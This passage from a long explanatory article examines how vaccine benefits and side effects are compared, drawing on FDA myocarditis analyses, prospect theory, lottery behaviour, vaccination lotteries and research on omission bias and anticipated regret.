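The same principle gives another break-even point for the reanalysis. Its 250 admissions for heart inflammation would do as much harm as its 181 for COVID-19 if each were 72% as bad (181/250). The FDA's data suggest that many were less serious than that. The median stay was one day, mainly for observation. But some patients were ill for longer. In a CDC follow-up at least 90 days later, 81% had recovered, while 26% were taking daily heart medication. Doctors also usually advise patients to avoid strenuous exercise for three to six months.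 COVID-19 can have lasting effects too, and in the FDA's model 24% of the young men in hospital with it needed intensive care.

Deaths may matter more than any difference between hospital stays. The FDA's two sets of figures imply between 2 and 11 deaths per 1,000 COVID-19 admissions at this age. Preventing 181 admissions per million men would therefore prevent between 0.4 and 2 deaths, though the vaccine would still cause 69 more admissions than it prevented. Even at the lower estimate, someone who considers one death worse than about 170 short hospital stays should favour the vaccine, provided that heart inflammation kills nobody. The FDA knew of no confirmed death from it, but a death rate of one in 600 among men hospitalised with heart inflammation would be enough to cancel the benefit of preventing 0.4 deaths.

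Whether the vaccine prevents more ICU admissions than it causes depends on which FDA document one uses. The published paper assumes no ICU admissions for heart inflammation, based on a dataset with 21 patients aged 18 to 29. By the rule of three, zero admissions among 21 patients is compatible with a rate as high as one in seven. In the approval memo, 47 of 128 patients were in intensive care. With the numbers in the reanalysis, the vaccine would prevent about 43 ICU admissions for COVID-19 and cause between zero and about 90.

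The reanalysis also leaves out infections that don't lead to hospital admission, although its inputs imply that vaccination prevents about 80,000 of them per million men. Many of these infections were probably only postponed. But if one in 1,000 would otherwise have led to a lasting illness, vaccination would have spared 80 people such an illness, more than the 69 extra admissions. Bourdon and colleagues acknowledge that their work is a demonstration and not a full evaluation of every outcome.

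### What a comparison needs to state

People comparing risks need to specify the group, because an average over a whole age group may not apply to anyone in it. In the reanalysis's most likely scenario, with heart inflammation after either dose included, vaccination lowers the risk of hospital admission from 638 to 415 per million for a man who has never had COVID-19, but raises it from 74 to 301 per million for a man who has. If infection is common enough, a severely obese man benefits from vaccination even after an earlier infection.

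The period over which risks and benefits are compared also affects the answer, because the vaccine's main risk comes at the start and its benefit builds up later. The FDA chose five months because people were due for a booster at that point. For an earlier comparison, US vaccine advisers chose 120 days, partly because people under 18 had no other vaccine available, according to *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (2021). Infection rates also need a stated period. When the European Medicines Agency published figures on the clots, it first labelled monthly infection rates as daily ones, a thirtyfold error that it later corrected in *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*.

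The choice of endpoint, the outcome counted on each side, can decide the result. The European agency made separate charts for hospital admissions, ICU admissions and deaths so that readers could see whether the balance changed. The FDA relied on different endpoints when its model's worst case for boys aged 16 and 17 who received Pfizer's vaccine showed more cases of heart inflammation than COVID-19 hospital admissions and deaths prevented. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Vaccine’s Benefit-Risk Assessment In Older Male Adolescents A Close Call* reports that the agency approved the vaccine anyway, citing milder cases prevented and benefits to public health. Those benefits are real, but readers can judge them only if the comparison includes them from the start.

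The balance also depends on what the vaccine is compared with. The FDA's model and the reanalysis both compare Moderna's vaccine with no vaccine, although young American men could also have Pfizer's. The FDA estimated that two doses of Pfizer's vaccine caused 131 admissions for heart inflammation per million men aged 18 to 24. If it protects as well as Moderna's, it prevents more admissions than it causes, even using the reanalysis's low estimate of 181 prevented. The practical question for many of these men was therefore which vaccine to have.

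A comparison should include a range for each uncertain input and the changes that would reverse the conclusion. Estimates of heart inflammation differed partly because researchers used different records. Citeline's *CDC Data More Positive on Myocarditis Benefit-Risk Than FDA's Assessment* notes that the CDC counted spontaneous reports while the FDA's worst case used insurance claims. Benefit estimates depend just as much on forecasts. In April 2021, official estimates for AstraZeneca's vaccine assumed another wave as large as the second, according to minutes from Britain's Commission on Human Medicines (CHM, 2021). That was a reasonable precaution, but someone in their twenties who expected few infections that summer would have needed a different estimate.

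None of these results can be applied directly to a young man deciding whether to get vaccinated in 2026. The Medical Letter gives rates of heart inflammation for the 2023–24 vaccines that are far below the rate for the second dose of Moderna's original vaccine. Nearly everyone has now had COVID-19 at least once, so the benefit of vaccination to a healthy young man has probably fallen too.

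## Small probabilities in lotteries and in side effects

The break-even calculations treat a 1 in 100,000 chance as exactly a tenth of a 1 in 10,000 chance. People choosing for themselves often do not, and lotteries supply the most familiar evidence. In early November 2026 the American lottery Powerball offered an estimated jackpot of $835 million, according to Boyette (2026), in *At $835M, tonight’s Powerball is among the top 10 jackpots*. A player picks five numbers from 69 and one more from 26. There are 11,238,513 ways to choose the five, so the chance that one ticket wins the jackpot is:

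1 / (11,238,513 × 26) = 1 in 292 million

Someone might buy a $2 lottery ticket and, the same week, refuse a vaccine because it seriously harms 1 in 100,000 recipients. That harm is about 2,900 times as likely as the jackpot. The two choices are partly consistent, because the ticket puts only $2 at risk and in both cases the person takes a remote possibility seriously. It is harder to explain why the same person does not take the disease seriously too, since its dangers are usually more likely than the vaccine's.

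### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risks, rather than how they should. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its main quantities.

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their present situation. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win about $202. People also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that differs from its probability. The weight is too large for unlikely outcomes and too small for likely ones, because a change in probability matters most near impossibility and near certainty. For example, raising a chance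 of winning from 0 to 10% affects choices more than raising it from 30% to 40%.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. From these choices Tversky and Kahneman worked out the sure amount that each student considered equal to each gamble. The median answers for gambles of $400 were:

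| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $400 | Worth $12 (average payoff $4) | Worth $377 (average payoff $396) |
| Losing $400 | As bad as losing $14 (average loss $4) | As bad as losing $380 (average loss $396) |

In the fourfold pattern, people seek risk when a gain is unlikely, as lottery players do, and avoid it when a loss is unlikely, as insurance buyers do. They do the opposite when the gain or loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern.

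### The weighting formula

Tversky and Kahneman described the weights with a formula in which p is the stated probability:

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

The median value of c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, every weight would equal its probability. For outcomes, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars a value of −2.25 × x^0.88, so the figure 2.25 measures loss aversion. The formula gives these weights:

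| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 42% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.089% | 0.035% |
| 1 in 292 million | 0.00069% | 0.00014% |

For a side effect with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the numerator is 0.00001^0.69, or 0.000355, and the denominator is almost exactly 1. The side effect is therefore weighted as if it struck about one person in 2,800. The lottery jackpot is weighted as if its probability were 1 in 146,000, about 2,000 times its actual probability. The same tendency to overweight small probabilities could lead people both to buy lottery tickets and to refuse vaccines.

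The figures should not be taken literally, however. The students saw no probability below 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman considered the fit reasonably good only between 5% and 95%. The side effect is a thousand times less likely than anything they tested, and the jackpot is nearly three million times less likely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

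Other curves fit the tested range about as well but give very different weights outside it. In 1998 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed one that, at a commonly used setting, gives a 5% chance a weight of 13%, the same as Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains. But it gives a 1 in 100,000 chance a weight of 0.75%, about 20 times the weight from their formula for losses, and it gives the jackpot a weight of about 1 in 1,000.

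Even the lower of these estimates seems too high for the jackpot. Powerball put the cash value of its jackpot at $115.1 million in mid-September 2026, so a ticket's chance at it was worth 39 cents on average. The 1992 formula, with loss aversion over the price included, predicts that a typical player would be willing to pay about $60 for that chance, yet many people decline to buy a ticket for $2.

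### Why weighting alone cannot explain refusal

Whichever curve is right, probability weighting has a more basic limit as an explanation of vaccine refusal, because it inflates the small risk of disease as well as the small risk of a side effect. Suppose an unvaccinated person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious illness, while a fully effective vaccine carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of equally serious harm. The formula gives the disease a weight of 17 in 10,000 and the side effect 3.5 in 10,000, so the disease still looks about five times as threatening.

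The order cannot change, because the weighting function always gives a larger probability a larger weight. Loss aversion doesn't change the order either, since both outcomes are losses and it multiplies each by 2.25. If the vaccine prevents only half of the illnesses, the vaccinated person's total chance of serious harm is 6 in 100,000 instead of 10, and the smaller total still gets the smaller weight. Weighting alone therefore cannot lead anyone to refuse a vaccine whose harm is rarer than the disease and no worse.

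Overweighting small probabilities can change the decision when the side effect is worse than the disease. In the Winton Centre's figures for low exposure to the virus, AstraZeneca's vaccine prevented 2.7 intensive-care admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties and caused 0.8 clots. Under the expected-harm rule, someone of that age should have refused the vaccine only if a clot seemed more than 3.4 times as bad as an admission. Applying the probability weights for losses lowers that threshold to about 2.3, so a person who thought a clot three times as bad would have refused because of the weighting.

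Weighting can also combine with framing to make a person refuse a vaccine. For example, a weak vaccine might lower the risk of serious illness from 10 to 8 in 100,000 and cause equally serious harm in 1 in 100,000. The total risk falls from 10 to 9 in 100,000, so a person who adds up the risks should accept the vaccine. But someone may judge the two changes separately, seeing the side effect as a new danger and the protection as a reduction in an old one. Going from zero to 1 in 100,000 adds 3.5 in 10,000 to the weights, whereas going from 10 to 8 in 100,000 removes only 2.5 in 10,000. The side effect then counts for more than the protection, although it is half as likely.

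The choice of reference point can have a similar effect. A healthy person may see protection as a gain and a side effect as a loss, so that loss aversion gives extra weight only to the side effect. Omission bias, the tendency to prefer a greater harm from not acting to a smaller harm from acting, also favours refusal. Each of these explanations depends on something besides a distorted probability.

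### Described and experienced risks

Prospect theory rests on experiments in which people read the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people learn about many risks from their own experience and that of people around them, and they may then treat rare events quite differently. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used vaccination to introduce this problem in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The child's doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen.

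They tested the idea on 100 students in Haifa with six choices between gambles. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which produced an outcome drawn at random from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. Three of the problems were:

| Choice | Took the first option after reading | After sampling |
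|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who had read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who had sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

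The main reason was that the students stopped sampling early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to recent results than to earlier ones, and the recent results seldom included the rare event.

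*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a smaller gap, averaging 9.7 points. In 36% of the choices people made after sampling outcomes, they had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. The gap shrank but persisted when people's samples matched the true odds. In some experiments with matching samples, people still gave rare events too much weight, though less than after reading about them.

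The gap also depends on whether one of the options is safe. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, by Hertwig and Wulff, reports a gap of 18.7 points when one option is safe and the other risky, but 7 points when both are risky. Getting vaccinated and staying unvaccinated both carry risks, so the laboratory evidence suggests a modest effect, unless people regard staying unvaccinated as safe.

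When a disease has become uncommon, a parent might well give more weight to a vaccine's side effect than to the disease, even if the disease is the larger risk. Suppose the disease seriously harms 1 in 10,000 unvaccinated people a year, and the parent would hear of any case among 300 unvaccinated acquaintances. The chance of hearing of none in a year is 97%, so the parent's experience will probably suggest a risk of zero, while the leaflet describes a side effect that affects 1 in 100,000. A parent who judges the disease by experience and the vaccine by the leaflet can therefore give the smaller risk more weight. This could not happen if the parent weighed both risks on a single curve that rises with probability.

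The same parent has probably also watched hundreds of vaccinated children come to no harm, which should make the side effect seem remote too. The explanation works only if the leaflet, or a story about one injured child, outweighs that experience. Familiarity with a disease also does not guarantee that people will accept protection against it. Eighteenth-century Parisians saw smallpox constantly, yet few accepted inoculation.

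Simulated experience may help people who have only read about the risks. In *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023) studied 1,255 unvaccinated and hesitant residents of Germany. Those who explored the benefits and harms of COVID-19 vaccination in an interactive simulation became more willing to be vaccinated than those who read the same facts as text. The study measured intentions, not actual vaccinations.

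### What people did with facts about COVID-19 vaccines

One experiment used real vaccines and side-effect risks of a few per million, far below the range that Tversky and Kahneman tested. In *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* (2024), Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur recruited 1,200 American adults in April 2022. Of these, 365 opposed COVID-19 vaccination, 373 were neutral and 462 supported it. Each participant said whether they would accept each of eight vaccines.

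The brand, technology and country of origin were always visible. Boxes on the screen hid three side effects, three benefits and the probability of each. For Pfizer's vaccine, one box contained "heart muscle inflammation" and another its frequency, 16 in a million. A box opened only while the cursor was over it, so the researchers could record which facts a person had looked at.

| | Opposed | Neutral | In favour |
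|---|---|---|---|
| Refused all eight vaccines | 62% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Decisions made without opening any box | 18% | 9% | 7% |
| Decisions made after opening every box | 47% | 58% | 66% |
| Decisions in which the person opened a side effect but not its probability | 15% | 13% | 9% |

People who looked at an extreme side effect, such as blood clots, but not at its probability were much more likely to refuse the vaccine. This is a case of probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. But people who read that a vaccine could cause a mild side effect, such as tiredness, and not how often, were more likely to accept it. Both associations were stronger than those with age, income, education or politics. Fuławka and colleagues point out that these associations do not establish causes. Someone who has already decided to refuse may read "blood clots"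 and see no reason to check the probability.

The team then fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. They valued each outcome using people's own ratings of how bad they would feel about a side effect and how good they would feel about being protected. In the neutral and favourable groups, the worst-rated side effects had about four times as much influence as the best-rated benefits. All three groups gave too much weight to small probabilities of side effects and too little to large probabilities of protection, though the neutral group distorted probabilities least. Most opponents were so inclined to refuse vaccines in general that the facts about a vaccine rarely changed their answer, and they seemed to disregard probabilities even after looking at them. Yet almost 30% of them would accept the Indian company Bharat Biotech's vaccine, for which the boxes listed only fever, headache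 and tiredness.

The estimate of loss aversion may be too high. The boxes described protection as a relative reduction, such as 95% fewer infections, and did not give the chance of catching COVID-19 without a vaccine. Someone who thought infection unlikely, or expected only a mild case, had good reason to care little about a 95% reduction. In the model, such a person could look loss-averse or insensitive to high probabilities without having made any mistake. The results on which boxes people opened do not depend on the model, so they are more reliable than its estimates.

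### Other reasons to buy a ticket

Lottery players may not be overweighting their small chance of winning. A ticket lets its owner enjoy imagining being rich for a few days before the draw, whether or not it wins. At the September 2026 jackpot, a $2 Powerball ticket returned about 71 cents on average before tax, 39 cents from the jackpot and about 32 cents from smaller prizes. The player may have paid the other $1.29 for that enjoyment, or to join in the conversation when colleagues bought tickets together.

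Most players buy only a few tickets, which supports this account. One ticket is enough for the daydream, and a second adds little to it. Under the 1992 formula, though, each additional ticket would add more weighted value than it costs until the player had more than 10,000.

Economists have also explained lottery play without assuming that buyers misjudge the odds. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested that a fortune large enough to change someone's place in society may be worth more to that person than its size in dollars implies. A lottery may be the only way an ordinary wage earner can see to get such a fortune. Some of the largest jackpots make a ticket look reasonable even without this argument. In December 2025 the Powerball prize reached $735.3 million in cash, according to Fortune's *You could win $1.6 billion with the right Powerball ticket, officials say* (2025).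 A ticket's chance at that prize was worth $2.52 on average, more than the ticket's price, though taxes and the risk of sharing the prize would have lowered that value.

Players may also stop distinguishing among very small chances. In October 2015, Powerball lengthened its jackpot odds from 1 in 175 million to 1 in 292 million. Wins became rarer, so prizes accumulated for longer, and the following January a record jackpot of nearly $1.6 billion drew enormous sales. Buyers would behave this way if they noticed the size of the prize and thought of the chance only as "possible".

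Hope may explain why someone buys a lottery ticket, but it does little to explain why the same person refuses a vaccine. There is some evidence that a common tendency contributes to both. Tversky and Kahneman found that students who put a high value on unlikely gains also tended to pay more to avoid unlikely losses. The correlation was a weak 0.23, but even answers to different questions about unlikely gains had a correlation of only 0.41. The experiment tested just 25 people on choices about money, so it doesn't show how often the same person plays the lottery and refuses vaccines for the same reason.

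### Vaccination lotteries

If people overweight small chances, a government could encourage vaccination by entering everyone who accepts a vaccine in a prize draw. Overweighting the chance of a prize might then offset overweighting the chance of a side effect. Ohio announced such a draw, Vax-a-Million, in May 2021, with five prizes of $1 million for vaccinated adults.

In *Vaccination Lottery?* (2021), Kim tested the idea in online sessions with 25 participants each, without mentioning vaccines. Participants could join a common effort in any of four rounds. Those who joined had a 95% chance of losing 20 points and a 5% chance of losing 140, with the larger loss standing for a rare side effect. Once 20 people had joined, everyone's income rose from 40 to 50 points a round, much as herd immunity protects unvaccinated people. In four lottery sessions, one of the people who joined could win 250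 points. Two of these sessions guaranteed a winner, and the other two would have one only if at least 20 people joined, which happened in neither. In another session, the people who joined would split the 250 points equally if there were at least 20 of them. A control session had no prize.

By the last round, 74% had joined in the lottery sessions, compared with 44% in the shared-payment session and 52% in the control session. The weighting formula can account for the lottery's advantage. Among 20 participants, an equal share is 12.5 points. A 1 in 20 chance of 250 points has the same average value, but if people weight that chance as 13%, it feels worth about 33 points. Weighting also makes the loss from joining feel like about 33 points instead of 26, leaving loss aversion aside. The lottery therefore gains about 20 points in appeal, while joining loses about 7.

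The experiment was small, with only one session each for the shared payment and the control. The difference between the lottery and the control barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499). People whose other answers showed probability weighting seemed to respond more to the lottery, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.085). The shared payment depended on 20 people joining. The lottery prize had that condition in only half of its sessions, although Kim found no significant difference in participation between the two kinds of lottery. A more important limitation is that the prize and the harm each had a chance of about 5%, which is within the range where the formula fits.

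The chance of winning a prize in Ohio was much smaller. More than 2.7 million adults entered the first draw, so an entry was worth about 36 cents on average. By the formula, it should have felt like about $34. Kim cites an early figure from the state's health department, which credited the draw with a 33% rise in vaccinations. But a comparison of the weeks before and after the announcement cannot separate the draw's effect from the effects of other events at the time. Pfizer's vaccine became available to children aged 12 to 15 in the same week, which may have led some of their parents to get vaccinated too.

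Researchers who compared Ohio with other states disagree about whether its lottery raised vaccination rates. Allan Walkey, Anica Law and Nicholas Bosch found no evidence of an increase among adults, in a 2021 paper in *JAMA*. Andrew Barber and Jeremy West estimated in 2022 that the lottery raised the vaccinated share of the population by 0.7 percentage points, at a cost of $68 per additional person vaccinated. David Lang and colleagues found no clear effect in a preregistered study, and neither did Dhaval Dave and colleagues in an analysis of lotteries in 19 states. Any effect was probably small, although at $68 a person even a small one could have been good value.

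The evidence is better for guaranteed payments than for lotteries, contrary to what Kim's result would suggest. In a randomised trial in Sweden, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that offering about $24 raised COVID-19 vaccination by 4.2 percentage points. In Philadelphia, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested whether better odds would make a lottery more persuasive. For each of three draws, they chose a postal district at random and reserved half of the prizes for its residents, which made their chances of winning 50 to 100 times those of other city residents. By the 1992 formula, a chance 50 times as large should have about 11 times the weight. Over the three draws, the researchers detected no overall increase in vaccinations in the chosen districts.

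## Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Some people may refuse a vaccine that is safer than the disease because they mind a death more when their own action causes it. Probability weighting alone cannot explain such a refusal. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov, 2004) defines omission bias as a preference for harm from omissions over "equal or lesser harm caused by acts". A parent who favours inaction loses nothing when the two harms are equal, but leaves the child at greater risk when the vaccine is less dangerous than the disease.

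### Omission bias, inertia, the status quo and regret

Children go unvaccinated for several reasons that look alike in a clinic's records. Some parents mean to book an appointment but never do, out of inertia rather than any judgement about harm. Others prefer to keep things as they are. Parents with omission bias have compared the dangers and count a death from the vaccine as worse than a death from the disease. Parents who anticipate regret imagine their child falling ill and ask which decision would be harder to live with. This can lead them to refuse the vaccine, but it can also lead them to accept it if they dread having left the child unprotected.

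Suppose school nurses vaccinate every pupil unless the parents return a refusal form. *Nudging Immunity* argues for this kind of default. Children whose parents never got round to booking would now receive the vaccine. Parents who object only to causing harm by acting should let the nurse go ahead, because refusing now requires them to act. Parents who still return the form must have some other objection.

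Experiments can separate omission bias from attachment to the status quo by making people act to keep things as they are. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which subjects in that position preferred to do nothing and let the status quo change. When both options led to something new, subjects still preferred the one that required no action. Later experiments, including some by Baron and Ritov, also found a separate attachment to the status quo. Ordinary vaccination decisions combine the two tendencies, because leaving a child unvaccinated both keeps things as they are and requires no action.

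### The flu question of 1990

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested the idea on vaccines in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic in which their child, if unvaccinated, had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Respondents gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child.

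Under the expected-harm rule, the break-even risk is 10 in 10,000, so a parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine risk below that. According to Baron and Ritov, most people gave much lower limits. Among the reluctant, the average was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk. A parent with a limit of 5 in 10,000 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000. If the parents of a million children did the same, 400 more children would die.

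One change to the question sharply reduced the reluctance. Ritov and Baron told some subjects that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Without that information, people may keep two separate tallies, with vaccine deaths as a loss and prevented flu deaths as a gain. Loss aversion would then make the vaccine deaths count for more. Using the factor of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from gambles, and leaving probability weighting aside, the highest acceptable risk would be:

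10 / 2.25 = 4.4 per 10,000

This is close to the average answer, though the factor comes from choices about money and the match may be a coincidence. Loss aversion does not explain why some people would accept no risk, as if the ten deaths the vaccine would prevent did not matter.

### A risk group that nobody can identify

Ritov and Baron also described a version in which the vaccine could kill only children in a certain risk group, and no test could show who belonged to it. Suppose that 1% of children are vulnerable and that the vaccine kills 5% of those. The risk to a child whose status is unknown is:

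0.01 × 0.05 = 5 in 10,000

This is the same as the risk from a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 children at random. Yet Ritov and Baron found that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard of a risk group. A risk group for death from the disease had no effect on their reluctance, so the subjects were not simply assuming that their own child was in the group.

Ritov and Baron argue that people were following a usually sensible rule of finding out whether a child is vulnerable before doing anything dangerous. If a test were available, 99% of the children in the example could have the vaccine in complete safety. But when there is no test, knowing that some children are vulnerable gives a parent no reason to choose differently, unless a test is likely to arrive before the epidemic does. The clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine posed a similar problem, because they depend partly on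 a chance mutation that no test can predict.

### Parents and the whooping cough vaccine

Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for omission bias in parents who had made real decisions about the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine. Some American parents at the time feared that the vaccine could cause brain damage. The team posted 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and 103 people replied. Of these, 43 said they had refused the vaccine for their children or would refuse it. These parents were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions, even after the researchers adjusted for stated beliefs about the danger (p = 0.004).

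Surveying the magazine's readers was a good way to find parents who had refused the vaccine, but the results do not show how common omission bias is among parents in general. The subscribers had chosen a magazine that debated the vaccine, and almost half of those who received the questionnaire did not return it. The survey also does not establish whether omission bias came before the refusal, because parents who had already refused may have answered the hypothetical questions in a way that fitted their decision.

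*Nudging Immunity* describes a later test by Marco DiBonaventura and Gretchen Chapman in which the two harms were better matched. Adults imagined a 10% chance of catching a disease and a vaccine that could cause the same disease, so they had no reason to think one outcome more severe than the other. A substantial proportion refused the vaccine even when its risk was 9% or less. The more omission bias people showed, the less likely they were to take a free and convenient flu vaccine.

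### Connolly and Reb's challenge

In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that nobody had convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to decide about a vaccine when the disease and the side effects were equally dangerous. In both groups a clear majority chose to vaccinate, whereas someone who prefers harm from inaction to harm from action should have declined.

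Connolly and Reb first objected to the questions used in the earlier work. Stating a maximum acceptable death rate requires people to trade off probabilities against outcomes, which is harder than choosing whether to vaccinate. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise a related criticism that some people hold fixed beliefs about matters of life and death and may rule out any option with a risk of death. The response scale was also a problem. Jiménez, Mesoudi and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, report that the choices ran from 0 to 10 deaths per 10,000. A respondent who would have vaccinated at 12 could not say so, and careless answers could only make people seem more reluctant. In two further experiments, Connolly and Reb showed how problems with the earlier measures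 could falsely suggest that most people opposed vaccination.

They also objected to both words in "omission bias". Few of their respondents mentioned action or inaction when explaining a choice. The regret that people expected to feel after a bad outcome predicted their choices, and it led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. On the word "bias", Connolly and Reb (2012), in *Towards Interactive, Internet-based Decision Aid for Vaccination Decisions*, point out that nobody had established what an unbiased decision would be in their scenario. When the risks are equal, neither the majority who vaccinate nor the minority who refuse has made a mistake.

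The result is good evidence against the idea that most people dislike vaccinating, but weaker evidence against omission bias itself. Americans are used to doctors recommending vaccines, and habit, trust or a wish to protect other people could outweigh a dislike of causing harm. People are also often poor at identifying the reasons for their own choices. And a decision at equal risk does not show what the same person would do if the vaccine killed 5 in 10,000 and the disease killed 10, where vaccinating is plausibly the unbiased choice.

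### Baron and Ritov's reply

In their 2004 article, Baron and Ritov collected new data with methods designed to meet the criticisms and again found omission bias. They also found that people varied widely, with some showing the opposite tendency, an action bias. They argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority has it. This is a fair point for vaccines, because measles can spread once immunity falls below about 95%, so refusal by one parent in ten would matter a great deal.

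Baron and Ritov also conceded that their data suggested the preference depends mainly on whether a person causes harm directly, and less on whether the person acts. A parent who phones the clinic to cancel a vaccination has acted, but if the child then catches measles, the virus is the direct cause. A vaccine's side effect comes directly from the injection the parent agreed to. This could be why some parents would still refuse if schools vaccinated by default.

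Other researchers asked whether people think the same symptoms are worse when a vaccine causes them. In Connolly and Reb's study, 60% of participants rated side effects and disease symptoms as equally serious, and only 8% rated the side effects as worse. Jiménez and colleagues asked 202 British and American women to imagine a one-year-old with symptoms such as vomiting or wheezing, caused either by a vaccine or by the disease it prevents. Neither the women's severity ratings nor their memory of the symptoms depended on the cause. Brown and colleagues had earlier found some sign of a difference for 9 of 13 symptoms. Omission bias does not require such a difference, because a parent can consider two fevers equally severe and still prefer not to cause one.

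### Replications and effect sizes

The clearest replication used stories unrelated to vaccines. In one story, from 1991, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. In the original experiment, 10 of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and nobody thought silence was worse. Jamison and colleagues showed each of 313 Americans only one ending, so that participants could not compare the two. Participants judged John more immoral when he recommended the dressing, by 0.45 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.47 in a second story.

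Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found that people judged harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions, with an average effect size of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that about two-thirds of people who judge a harmful act rate it as worse than the average rating for a harmful omission. Some signs suggested that unpublished null results had inflated the average, but the effect survived most corrections for this.

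Those numbers probably overstate the effect on vaccination. John wants to hurt his rival, whereas a parent wants the child to be safe. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that researchers should separate people's own choices from their moral judgements of others, because the two may have different explanations. In the meta-analysis, effects were larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

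### What people expect to regret

Anticipated regret could produce omission bias if people expect to feel worse about harm from acting than about harm from not acting. Baron and Ritov asked 62 Israeli students about two investors, one who had kept his shares and one who had switched. Each made 6,000 shekels but would have made 10,000 had he chosen differently. Two-thirds of the students thought the one who kept his shares would feel better. A common explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do.

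Regret also depends on what people expect to find out. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995), subjects considered vaccination and several other decisions. They tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the person deciding would learn the outcome of vaccinating or not vaccinating.

Outside these experiments, expected regret over not acting is at least as influential as expected regret over acting. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants, and the studies examined vaccination more often than any other behaviour. The more people expected to regret not acting, the more they intended to act (a correlation of 0.52) and the more often they did (0.29). Expected regret over acting had the opposite associations (−0.45 and −0.28). A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation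 in behaviour, and most of the studies used convenience samples.

Health campaigns can try to use this by asking people to imagine falling ill without a vaccine. In *The Effect of Anticipated Regret on Flu Vaccination Campaigns*, an experiment with 110 people, such a prompt raised the intention to have a flu vaccine by 0.45 standard deviations. But 12 of the 55 people who received the prompt had been vaccinated the year before, compared with 5 of the 55 who did not receive it, so the groups may have differed from the start. The review *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect* found one experiment that tried to raise regret over inaction, and the attempt had no significant effect on intentions.

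### The argument that refusal is an error

Baron and Ritov call the preference a bias because it prevents people from achieving their own goals. It can persist when people are aware of it, so they do not rest their case on showing that people break rules they accept. Applied to a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 and a disease that kills 10, the argument has four premises:

1. The parent should choose what is best for the child.
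2. A death from the vaccine is as bad for the child as a death from the disease.
3. Vaccination lowers the child's chance of dying from 10 to 6 in 10,000, and nothing else differs between the options.
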